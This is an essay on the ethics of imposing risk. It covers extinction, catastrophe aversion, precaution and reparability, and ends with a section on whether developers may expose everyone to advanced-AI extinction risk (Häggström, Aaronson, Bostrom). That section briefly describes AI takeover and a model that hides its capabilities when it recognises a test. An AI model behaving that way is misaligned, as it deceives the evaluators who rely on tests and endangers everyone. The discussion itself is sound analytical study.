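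Using living claimants works when the danger also affects someone alive today. Goedhart lived near the site, and the young Germans will still be alive after 2030. If a company buried waste under uninhabited land where many people will later live, it might be hard to find a claimant with an injury of their own. Mira would then depend on a prosecutor, an ombudsman or a statute.

### If there are no future people

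If Mira will exist, she can at least have rights and complaints. But if humanity dies out next century, before she is born, neither she nor anyone after her will ever live. A utilitarian can say that this is a loss, because their lives would have been worth living. The same view gives us reason to create as many happy people as we can, which many people find hard to accept. Most parents of two do not think they have wronged, or even neglected, a third child they never conceived.

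In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns takes a contractualist view and considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause living people pain or early death, and cause them distress. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist have no point of view from which to object, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person.

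For those reasons, most ways in which humanity could end would be wrong. A war or an epidemic that killed everyone would violate the claims of eight billion people. Even a painless end could do serious harm. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do, from medical research to writing books, would lose its point for them if they knew nobody would come after them. But on Finneron-Burns's view, nobody would be wronged if everyone alive freely decided not to have children, felt no regret and lived comfortably to the end.

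Johann Frick offers a different explanation in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He thinks that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for individual people, because humans reason, respond to moral claims, make art and music, and remember their history. In his view, we should respond to this kind of value by preserving what has it. We therefore have a reason to make sure that humanity survives, although we don't owe this to the people who would be born.

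Frick's reason to prevent extinction, unlike the utilitarian's, does not grow stronger with each additional life. Someone who values a language wants people to go on speaking it but need not want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, someone could think it terrible for humanity to die out but be indifferent between five billion and ten billion people in each future generation. The view therefore explains why extinction would be terrible without implying a duty to have more children. Utilitarians can object that it gives too little weight to the difference between a long, flourishing future and a small band of survivors, since humanity exists in both. Frick's defenders could answer that art, science and moral life also deserve preserving and that a small band might lose them, but they would then have to say how much of each is enough.

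The two views agree about the war and the epidemic, but they can differ on how much to spend on preventing them. For Finneron-Burns, a small risk of extinction is mostly a small risk of early death for each living person, so it also falls under Curran's argument that the claims of patients who are already dying outweigh such risks. Frick can add the value of humanity to the claims of living people. Contractualists can allow this if they treat their theory as an account of what people owe to one another rather than the whole of morality. But a government that accepts both kinds of reason has to weigh the value of humanity, which is not any particular person's complaint, against the complaints of identifiable living people, and Frick's account of value includes no method for doing so.

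## What changes when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible?

In one sense, a danger that threatens everyone equally is as fair as a danger can be. The sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) wrote in *Living on the Volcano of Civilization*, part of his book *Risk Society*, that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Rich people can move away from a factory, but they drink from the same water mains and breathe the same air as everyone else. Ferretti takes up the point in a note to *Risk and Distributive Justice*, writing that global risks such as global warming and nuclear fission have an equalising effect in so far as people regard them as catastrophic for humanity.

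Beck wrote that wealth gathers at the top of society and risks at the bottom, and that well-off people can still buy some safety through where they live and what they eat. He claimed that these private means of escape shrink as the dangers grow. Even so, a famine or a nuclear war would probably hit the poor first, because the rich could store food or fly elsewhere, and the inequality would disappear completely only if nobody escaped.

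A regulator who cares only about equal shares of risk therefore has no objection to site C, where one accident would kill all one million inhabitants. The shares would stay equal even if the accident became a thousand times more likely, but moving half the inhabitants to safety would make them unequal.

Contractualists who judge risks ex ante have a similar difficulty. Each person's prospects are as good at C as at A, so an objection to catastrophes has to rest on something other than those prospects.

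### Equal risks can make the worst outcome more likely

Equalizing risk may even make matters worse. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent risks of death. A regulator can set their risks at 10% each, or at 15% for Ann and 5% for Bob.

| Ann's and Bob's risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 15% and 5% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% | 0.2 |

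The expected deaths are the same, but the equal split has the higher chance that both die. This is true in general. If the risks are p + d and p − d, the chance that both die is

(p + d)(p − d) = p² − d²

which is highest when d is zero. The equal split also has the higher chance that nobody dies, so it makes both extremes more likely.

Ralph Keeney, an expert in decision analysis, established the general result in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). In the two-person case, let b₁ be the badness of one death and b₂ the badness of two. The equal split is better only if

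0.18b₁ + 0.01b₂ < 0.185b₁ + 0.0075b₂

and this simplifies to b₂ < 2b₁. So a regulator who judges only by the number of deaths, and who still prefers equal risks, must think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Someone who is averse to catastrophes thinks the opposite and has to prefer the unequal split. A regulator who simply counts expected deaths treats the second death as exactly as bad as the first, and so has no preference.

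The result depends on judging outcomes by the number of deaths alone. A regulator can also value equal shares of risk for their own sake and weigh this against the chance of the worst outcome. For small independent risks, this trade-off hardly matters. If two people face risks of 1.5 and 0.5 in a million, making the risks equal raises the chance that both die by about one in four trillion.

Most real catastrophes have a common cause, so the risks to different people are not independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) therefore consider Keeney's result of limited relevance and extend it to dependent risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. The conflict between catastrophe aversion and risk equity remains as long as shifting risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not weaken the dependence between their risks.

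Making deaths less correlated can remove the conflict Keeney found between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe. Suppose one plant exposes Ann to a 15% risk of death and Bob to a 5% risk, and any accident that kills Bob also kills Ann. The chance that both die is then 5%. If two smaller plants stand far apart and each exposes one of them to an independent 10% risk, that chance falls to 1%. The expected deaths are still 0.2, and Ann and Bob now face equal risks. Engineers who separate dangerous units can therefore sometimes give a regulator both a fairer distribution of risk and a lower chance of catastrophe.

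### Are a thousand deaths together worse than a thousand apart?

Some groups of people should face a risk together, while others should split up. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, note that the American president and vice-president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both, although this nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies. They contrast this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of being on the defective one, however the family divides up. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then hardly anyone would be left to grieve.

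Survey evidence mostly contradicts the assumption, made by engineers in the 1970s, that society dreads large accidents out of proportion to the deaths. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between options with the same expected deaths but a different spread. People preferred the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and the less catastrophic one in three, and the other three were mixed.

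One of the exceptions, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), tested Keeney's ideas directly. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N with an independent 1 in N risk for everybody. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but the independent risks could kill several people. A majority seemed to prefer the single certain death.

These surveys are a weak guide to policy. The choices were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 people. The answers also depend on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described by the number of deaths, 78% preferred a gamble in which all 600 might die to the certain death of 400, but when the same options were described by the number of people saved, 72% preferred the certain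 result. People who choose the gamble may also simply dislike condemning anyone to certain death.

The usual welfarist formulas also give no extra weight to large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich show that the standard utilitarian and prioritarian functions assign the same value whether or not deaths occur together, and note that the same is true of the main economic models of climate change. A function can give catastrophes extra weight only if the value it assigns to saving one person depends on how many others are dying. Many scholars dislike this feature because the well-being of people unaffected by a policy could then change how the policy is judged.

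Welfarists have a simpler reason to worry about disasters, which is that deaths are only part of the loss. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three threats. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each threat has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first threat first, because he thinks that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. The survivors would have few doctors, little food and perhaps no government. An analyst who counts these losses can give the first threat priority without assuming a special aversion to catastrophe.

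This argument is strong for disasters on that scale, but weaker for an explosion that kills 300 people in a country of millions. The hospitals and the government would still work, and it is hard to see why those 300 deaths should count for more than 300 deaths on the roads.

### A limit that tightens as the death toll rises

Regulators of dangerous plants have nevertheless often given large accidents extra weight. An analysis of a plant usually has two results, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. One is the individual risk at each location. The other is the societal risk, which analysts draw as an F-N curve. For each number N, the curve gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it. As TU Delft's *Safety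 Standards* explains, such a line has a base point C and a slope α, so that

F ≤ C / N^α

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, which treats every death alike. The traditional Dutch line for hazardous plants has a slope of 2 and a base point of 1 in 1,000, and applies to accidents that kill ten or more people.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency per year | Frequency multiplied by deaths |
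|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |

Every tenfold rise in the death toll makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The Dutch use this limit as a guide value, so officials may depart from it if they give reasons.

Site C's accident has a yearly chance of 1 in a million, which exceeds the line by a factor of a billion. Sites A and B don't exceed it, since their deaths come one at a time. But B fails the Dutch ceiling on individual risk, which A and C just meet, so only A satisfies both rules.

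Applying the line can also lead a regulator to reject the plant with fewer expected deaths. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, and another has a 2 in 1 billion yearly chance of one that kills a thousand. The first is just acceptable and the second has twice the permitted risk, yet the first has fifty times as many expected deaths. A regulator who chooses the first plant has to explain why avoiding the rarer, larger accident justifies the additional expected deaths.

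Dutch policy has been inconsistent about this. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the limits for hazardous plants give extra weight to accidents that kill many people, whereas the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences value every death equally. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports that officials had based the flood standards of the time largely on such analyses and had not considered loss of life separately. Those standards would thus have given no extra weight to large death tolls, although a flood could kill far more people than most chemical accidents.

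### When nobody knows the probability

Analysts need accident frequencies to draw an F-N curve, but a new technology may have no record of accidents from which to estimate them. Beck complained that studies of reactor safety consider only the risks that engineers can quantify. He wrote that however small the probability, "it is too large when one accident means annihilation".

The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. At the 1992 United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement, calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. Defenders of the principle agree, as Morgan-Knapp observes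 in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015), that regulators should be more cautious than someone who maximises expected value, but they disagree about how much more cautious.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it would be absurd, since nobody could cross a road to collect a prize. But Rawls had described conditions under which maximin makes sense:

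- The people deciding have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner adds that the possible outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can stop a project with an invented horror story.

A microbe designed to break down plastic in the sea might spread to farmland and ruin the soil, and nobody can say how likely this is. The figures for this example are invented net benefits.

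| Option | The microbe stays harmless | The microbe spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Release it at sea | 100 | −100,000 |
| Use it only in sealed tanks | 90 | 90 |
| Do not use it | 0 | 0 |

Someone who maximises expected value would release the microbe if its chance of spreading were below about 1 in 10,000, and would otherwise use the tanks. But nobody knows whether the chance is above or below that figure. All of Gardiner's conditions hold, since the extra 10 units matter little, famine is unacceptable, and microbes can spread. Maximin therefore favours the tanks. It also rules out a ban, which would give up 90 units for no extra safety.

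If using the microbe at sea would save a million lives a year and using it in tanks would save very few, the second condition would fail and maximin would not be appropriate. This restriction makes Gardiner's version plausible but also narrow, because regulators usually know something about probabilities and the gains from a new technology are often large.

Sunstein defends a similar rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If regulators face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they should identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the option that eliminates the worst of them. He adds that the precautions must not create catastrophic risks themselves, should be cost-effective, and should not put extreme burdens on those least able to bear them. The last condition addresses who bears the burden of precaution, which most versions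 leave out. If a ban on a cheap pesticide raises food prices, for example, the poor lose most.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein is better known for attacking broader versions of the principle. If regulators must act against every activity that might cause serious harm, he argues, they must also act against their own precautions. Closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal, which kills people too, and banning the microbe leaves the plastic in the sea. Since every option involves some danger, including doing nothing, the principle forbids them all and so gives no guidance.

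The narrow versions avoid this objection. They apply only to realistic threats of catastrophe, and most precautions do not pose one. They also compare options with each other, so they always permit at least the option with the least bad worst case. The objection succeeds against the Wingspread Statement if one reads "precautionary measures" as a ban, but a safety valve or a smaller trial is also a precautionary measure.

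The choice is harder when the remedy could also be catastrophic. Geoengineering could cool the planet if warming became severe, but Rheinberger and Treich note that it could itself cause a catastrophe. If the worst case with geoengineering is about as bad as the worst case without it, maximin does not help, and people have to estimate probabilities, however roughly.

Morgan-Knapp offers a non-welfarist form of precaution that also avoids forbidding everything. A regulator may allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose from it. He considers fracking, which extracts gas from shale and may pollute groundwater. A homeowner who earns nothing from the gas has a reason to reject the drilling even if its total benefits are large. The regulator can require stronger well casings than a cost-benefit analysis would justify, or make the gas companies share their profits with the neighbours,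 instead of banning the drilling. Even Amish people who never fly could benefit overall from air travel if a tax on it paid for their schools.

This proposal is weaker for large disasters. The risk is acceptable partly because victims are promised compensation, and Morgan-Knapp himself points out that a company that causes great harm is likely to go bankrupt before it has paid. He suggests requiring the company to buy bonds worth the damages in the worst case. When the bonds fall due, the holder gets back the price plus interest, minus whatever went to victims. The company can sell the bonds in the meantime, so it does not have to lock up all that money. This could work for polluted wells, but not for an accident that destroyed a country, because no company could buy bonds on that scale and the dead could not be compensated.

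His test also uses expected value, so an ordinary benefit can outweigh a tiny chance of disaster. Jonker (2020) argues in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* that people may reasonably object to this. In his example, a rescuer can save someone from choking either by kicking down a neighbour's door or by blowing it open with explosives, which has a small chance of burning down the house. The expected damage may be equal, but the rescuer owes the neighbour a different justification for using explosives, because people may reasonably care more about the worst outcome than about the average one. Jonker concludes that respect for people's autonomy requires institutions to be averse to risk when the losses would fall on the most vulnerable and the institutions cannot respond reliably to the attitudes of the people affected.

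This helps to explain why imposing a small chance of ruin can be wrong even if everyone gains on average, but it does less to explain what is special about a catastrophe. Each inhabitant of A and C faces the same chance of dying, so caution about their own fate gives them no reason to prefer either site. To prefer A, they must also care about what happens to everyone else.

### What waiting is worth

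Catastrophes are often irreversible, and welfarists have an independent argument for taking care with irreversible decisions. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in 1974, and it doesn't require any special dislike of risk.

A government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam would bring benefits of 30 in each of two periods. The valley's plants may contain a useful medicine, and laboratory tests will show before the second period whether they do. The valley has a 50% chance of being worth 100 in the second period and a 50% chance of being worth nothing.

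| Decision | The valley is valuable | The valley is worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Never build | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait for the tests | 100 | 30 | 65 |

If the government compares only building now with never building, it will build the dam. But if it waits, it can keep the valley if the tests succeed and build the dam if they fail, which is worth 65 on average. Waiting is the best choice, even though it gives up 30 in the first period.

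The advantage depends on the tests. Without them, the government would learn nothing by waiting, and its best choice in the second period would be to keep the valley, for an average of 50. The information from the tests raises that average by 15, a gain economists call the option value (strictly, the quasi-option value) of keeping the valley.

The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it could build now, collect 30, and still make the right choice later. Building now would then be worth 95, so there would be no reason to wait.

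Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the dam would prevent a flood that causes damage of 10 in the first period, waiting is worth only 55 and the government should build. The same applies to a medicine or a source of clean energy, because deaths during the delay are irreversible. Sunstein also points out that money spent on precautions often cannot be recovered. So irreversibility is a reason to look for permanent losses from both acting and waiting, and it is not always a reason to hold back.

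The argument works best if information arrives while people wait. But with many technologies, people learn about the dangers mainly by using them. They can still limit their possible losses by starting with small trials, as with the microbe in its tanks. Some disasters, however, leave no second period in which to use what was learned. Beck described hazards so destructive that "action afterwards would be practically impossible". People would have to learn about such hazards before the first accident.

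### Harm beyond repair

Arrow and Fisher treat losing the valley as a cost like any other. If the dam brought 40 per period instead of 30, building now would be worth 80 and waiting only 70, so by their reasoning the government should flood the valley before anyone has tested the plants.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores a principle that does not weigh the loss in this way. She is looking for a moral rule strict enough to exclude the kind of large-scale risk that has ended in catastrophe before, but not so strict that it halts desirable progress. She suggests two versions of the principle that people should not impose risks of harm that nobody could repair.

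One version of the principle forbids harm that could never be repaired because a whole kind of thing would be lost. It would forbid a dam that wiped out the only population of a fish species, whatever the dam's benefits. The other version forbids harm that could be repaired in principle but exceeds what people could realistically repair. For example, if a country could clean up 500 square kilometres after a nuclear accident, it could accept a plant whose worst accident would contaminate 400, but not one whose worst accident would contaminate 2,000.

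Repair differs from compensation. A company that pays the fishermen after an oil spill has compensated them, but it has repaired the damage only when the fish are back. The principle is non-welfarist because Hayenhjelm has a reason to prefer restoring the bay even if paying for its loss would leave everyone equally well off. A welfarist would have no reason to prefer restoration in that case.

She argues that the principle also suits our limited knowledge, because people deciding about risks are often unsure how likely the outcomes are, whether their models are right, and even which moral theory is correct. It is easier to check whether a country has the crews and equipment to clean up a spill than to estimate the chance of a spill in a million years. The second version also allows progress, because a country that wants a larger plant can first train more crews.

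The first version has more trouble with Nozick's question about small probabilities. Almost any road or farm has some tiny chance of wiping out a rare beetle, so without a minimum probability the principle would forbid nearly everything. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic would help, though somebody would have to judge which threats are realistic. The permanent loss of a kind is also not always a harm. Doctors deliberately eradicated smallpox in nature, and few people regret it. If only the loss of a kind counts, the first version does not explain what is wrong with risking a person's death, which is also irreversible.

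### Which of these rules rest on welfare?

The table shows what each rule rests on and how it applies to site C.

| Rule | What it rests on | Its objection to site C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of risk | Fair division | None |
| Nobody may expect to lose (Morgan-Knapp) | What one can justify to each person | None, if everyone gains on average |
| Aversion to catastrophe | Welfare | A million deaths together are worse than a million apart |
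| The Dutch limit line | Harm, counted in deaths | The accident is a billion times too likely |
| Maximin, under Gardiner's conditions | Welfare or other goods, depending on how one measures outcomes | None while the probability is known |
| The Anti-Catastrophe Principle | Mainly welfare, with some concern for who pays | None while the probability is known |
| Option value | Welfare | Building should wait, if a safer design may soon appear |
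| Reparability | A duty not to risk what nobody can restore | Nobody could repair the loss of a whole community |

Maximin appears between the two camps because Rawls applied it to rights, opportunities and income, while an economist could apply it to well-being. The limit line is close to welfarism because it ignores who dies and whether they agreed to the risk, but a strict welfarist would also consider the plant's benefits rather than treat the line as a fixed limit.

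The rules about fair shares and individual complaints, which most protected the poor residents of B, give the weakest grounds for rejecting C. A non-welfarist who wants to reject C needs a reason that does not depend on anyone's share, such as Hayenhjelm's duty or the value Frick finds in humanity's survival.

Rejecting C, whatever the reason, almost certainly means that more people will die. Over forty years, the plant at C has a 1 in 25,000 chance of killing anybody. If it goes to A instead, it is nearly certain to kill about forty people. The expected number of deaths is the same at both sites. A regulator who chooses A has to be able to tell forty families that their relatives died to protect a whole population from an accident that was very unlikely to happen.

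## Is it fair to expose everyone to the risks of advanced AI?

A few companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable AI systems. The companies' owners and customers will probably benefit first if the technology succeeds, but outsiders already bear some of its burdens. In 2026, for example, families in Southaven had not consented to the noise of the turbines that power SpaceXAI's data centre, but they were living with it.

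Those families know which company to complain about. Some researchers fear a much larger harm, in which a future AI system kills everyone. On that view, advanced AI is like site C, where one accident would kill the whole population, but with eight billion inhabitants.

### A taxi driver who asks first

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives a three-step argument for this fear. First, people can build machines that far exceed them in the abilities needed to take over the world. Second, they may do so soon. Third, unless developers manage to give such a machine goals that fit human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense. Häggström thinks the second step, the timing, is the most open to reasonable debate.

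The paper opens with a thought experiment in which the reader is in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills all four people in the car.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release a model called GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. First, nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. Second, the good that the model might do and the number of lives at risk are both far greater. Third, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

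The second difference is less clear than the others, since larger benefits are a reason to accept more risk. Häggström and those who want to press ahead mainly disagree about whether the benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but this does not show that the decision was right, just as the engineers were not justified in leaving the weak bridge alone merely because it held. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The three who studied the question found this very unlikely but called for more work, and the army tested the bomb anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know this at the time.

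### How much risk of extinction is acceptable?

Nobody can demand a risk of zero. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, which is far less than the risk of crossing a street. So there must be some acceptable level above that, and he asks whether one in a million would do. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths are

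8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Each person would face the same risk as an inhabitant of A or C in a year, which is just within the Dutch limit for a single plant. A regulator who looks only at individual risk might approve the model, but one who counts expected deaths would want a very good reason to approve a product that kills 8,000 people on average.

Häggström gives the figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Counting the people who might live on Earth in the future, conservatively estimated at 10¹⁶, raises the expected loss from the same one-in-a-million risk to ten billion lives. He considers this step unnecessary, since the people alive now are reason enough to worry.

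The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%. A 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and gives each person about the same risk as living at site B for 22 years. According to Häggström, Aaronson argues that other dangers threaten humanity anyway, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the 2%. But in *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (2023) also says that "curiosity and wonder" are a central part of why he wants such models in the world. One could offer protection from other dangers as a reason to anyone, because everyone would be safer if AI provided it, but curiosity is no reason for someone who doesn't share it.

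The parameter is also easy to misuse. Aaronson applies it to the continued development of AI as a whole. If OpenAI treated 2% as acceptable for one model, it could say the same about the next, and so could its competitors. With independent risks, the chance that humanity survives n releases is

0.98ⁿ

which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 1 in 1,700. The risks are unlikely to be independent in practice, since later models may share the flaws of earlier ones or benefit from better safety methods. Still, a limit for each release does not limit the total, just as a limit for each plant does not protect a neighbourhood with ten of them.

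Häggström thinks the actual risk is in the double-digit percentages, far above any level he would accept. He reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25%. These are personal judgements, not based on any record of accidents. Häggström therefore wants developers to prove before a release that the risk is small, and argues that their present tests cannot do so. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run.

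### Why nobody has consented

A patient can refuse an operation without affecting anyone else's treatment, but one person can avoid a technology's extinction risk only if it is stopped for everyone. If everyone had a veto, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the technology, which is the problem of paralysis again. Häggström points out that the same rule would have stopped most of the technical progress that made people richer. He also cites Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

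Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit projects that affect whole societies. Companies would instead need democratic consent from the population, which requires elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who know enough about it. He wrote in 2025 that none of this existed. He adds that even successful AI development would disrupt work and most other parts of life, so people should have a say even if they think extinction is unlikely.

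In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström later asked for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". This standard would rule out leaving the decision to American voters, even though most of the leading companies are in the United States. But no institution can hold such a vote, and a majority could still impose the risk on those who voted against it, as it can when a town agrees to a power plant. Even so, the case for a vote is stronger for AI, because the town could move the plant further from the houses, while nobody can move a risk of extinction away from the people who object to it.

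### The case for accepting the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive may have good reason to accept a very high risk from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. In his view, those who hold back because AI might kill everyone forget that everyone will die without it too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could help to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

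He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now or never do. Let L be the number of years a person has left without it, G the number of years they would have if the launch went well, and x the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching increases the person's life expectancy if

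(1 − x) × G > L

which means that

x < 1 − L/G

Bostrom sets L at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. For G, he imagines that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy person in their early twenties. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 98.6%.

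A launch can also wait while researchers make AI safer. If the initial risk is p and falls at a continuous rate r, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. Average life expectancy with this wait is 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. After fifty years the risk would be below 4%, but life expectancy would be about 414 years, because more than 70% of the people now alive would have died waiting.

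The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. In it, everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Most people's risk is low for decades and then rises, so more of them would survive a nine-year delay than in the model.

Bostrom also lets each additional year of life count for less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. With the curvature he takes from health economics, the break-even risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to about 93%. If value grows with the square root of the years remaining, the break-even risk falls to 83%. It stays high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

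Insofar as he gives practical advice, it is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it. He reasons that they can learn most about its safety once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

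### Whose lives would be longer?

The calculation assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. The table applies the same formula to people with different prospects. The examples are illustrations, although Bostrom considers a version in which everyone gets 60 years instead of 1,400.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if the launch succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and ill | 10 | 1,400 | 99% |
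| Average, with the full benefit | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Young, with the full benefit | 60 | 1,400 | 96% |
| Average, with modest help from new drugs | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Average, with no access to the new medicine | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Whether a person gets the medicine matters far more than their age or health. At a 50% risk, life expectancy rises from 40 to 700 years for people who get the full benefit, falls from 40 to 30 for someone who would get 60 years, and falls by half for someone with no access.

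Average life expectancy can rise even when many people's life expectancy falls. Suppose a successful launch would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years for half of humanity and leave it at 40 for the other half. The average after a successful launch would be 720 years, so the break-even risk for the average is 94%. At a 90% risk, average life expectancy still rises from 40 to 72 years, but it rises to 140 for the first half and falls to 4 for the second. A planner who maximises average life expectancy would approve the launch, even though half the world would lose nine-tenths of its expected years to lengthen other people's lives.

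Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, because they have less to lose and more to gain, or less time to wait. A prioritarian would therefore want superintelligence sooner than a utilitarian. This contradicts the usual assumption that concern for the vulnerable calls for caution, and it is the strongest part of his case. A government that delays a launch to protect healthy people must justify the delay to patients who will die during it.

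For the poor, however, the argument depends on whether they get the benefits. Bostrom mentions that the leading country's citizens and the people who launch the system might gain more than others, but treats the question as outside the scope of his paper. Without an answer, the prioritarian argument could count for or against launching, because poor people have the most to gain if they get the cures but face the same risk of extinction if they don't.

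### What the critics say

One objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of extinction could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The simplest model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of humanity. Most people would be horrified by an offer to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble, with its 97% chance of extinction, even worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could have children.

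Bostrom replies that he did not mean to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the consequences are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. The first reply is fair, but the second relies on a difference between acts that calculations of life expectancy leave out. If that difference matters when someone proposes to kill 97% of humanity, it may also matter when a company decides to put all of humanity at risk.

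Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly ignores what people want. He thinks that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question mad. Many also care about what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but only for people already alive. He argues that the wish to protect one's grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels the wish to save one's grandparents, which favours haste.

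A defender of Bostrom could reply that people would change their minds if they thought the question through. Häggström calls this paternalism. He accepts some forms of paternalism, but not one that offers radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

Another weakness is that the baseline, in which people die at the usual ages without superintelligence, leaves out slower routes to longer lives, such as medical research with less powerful AI. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait, and he calculates what would happen if death rates fell sharply before superintelligence was launched. But he doubts that rates will fall quickly without superintelligence, and he assumes in his main results that they won't.

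Bostrom adds that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics and is working out what follows from that part. In the paper he denies that the analysis by itself supports any particular policy. Häggström is not satisfied, because he thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which question to answer first and which to put off.

His main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission stand out. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, chooses a surgeon and can get a second opinion. If the patient refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even if he is right about the odds. In the case of AI, the surgeon would operate on eight billion people at once, most of whom have never met him, and would profit if they survived.

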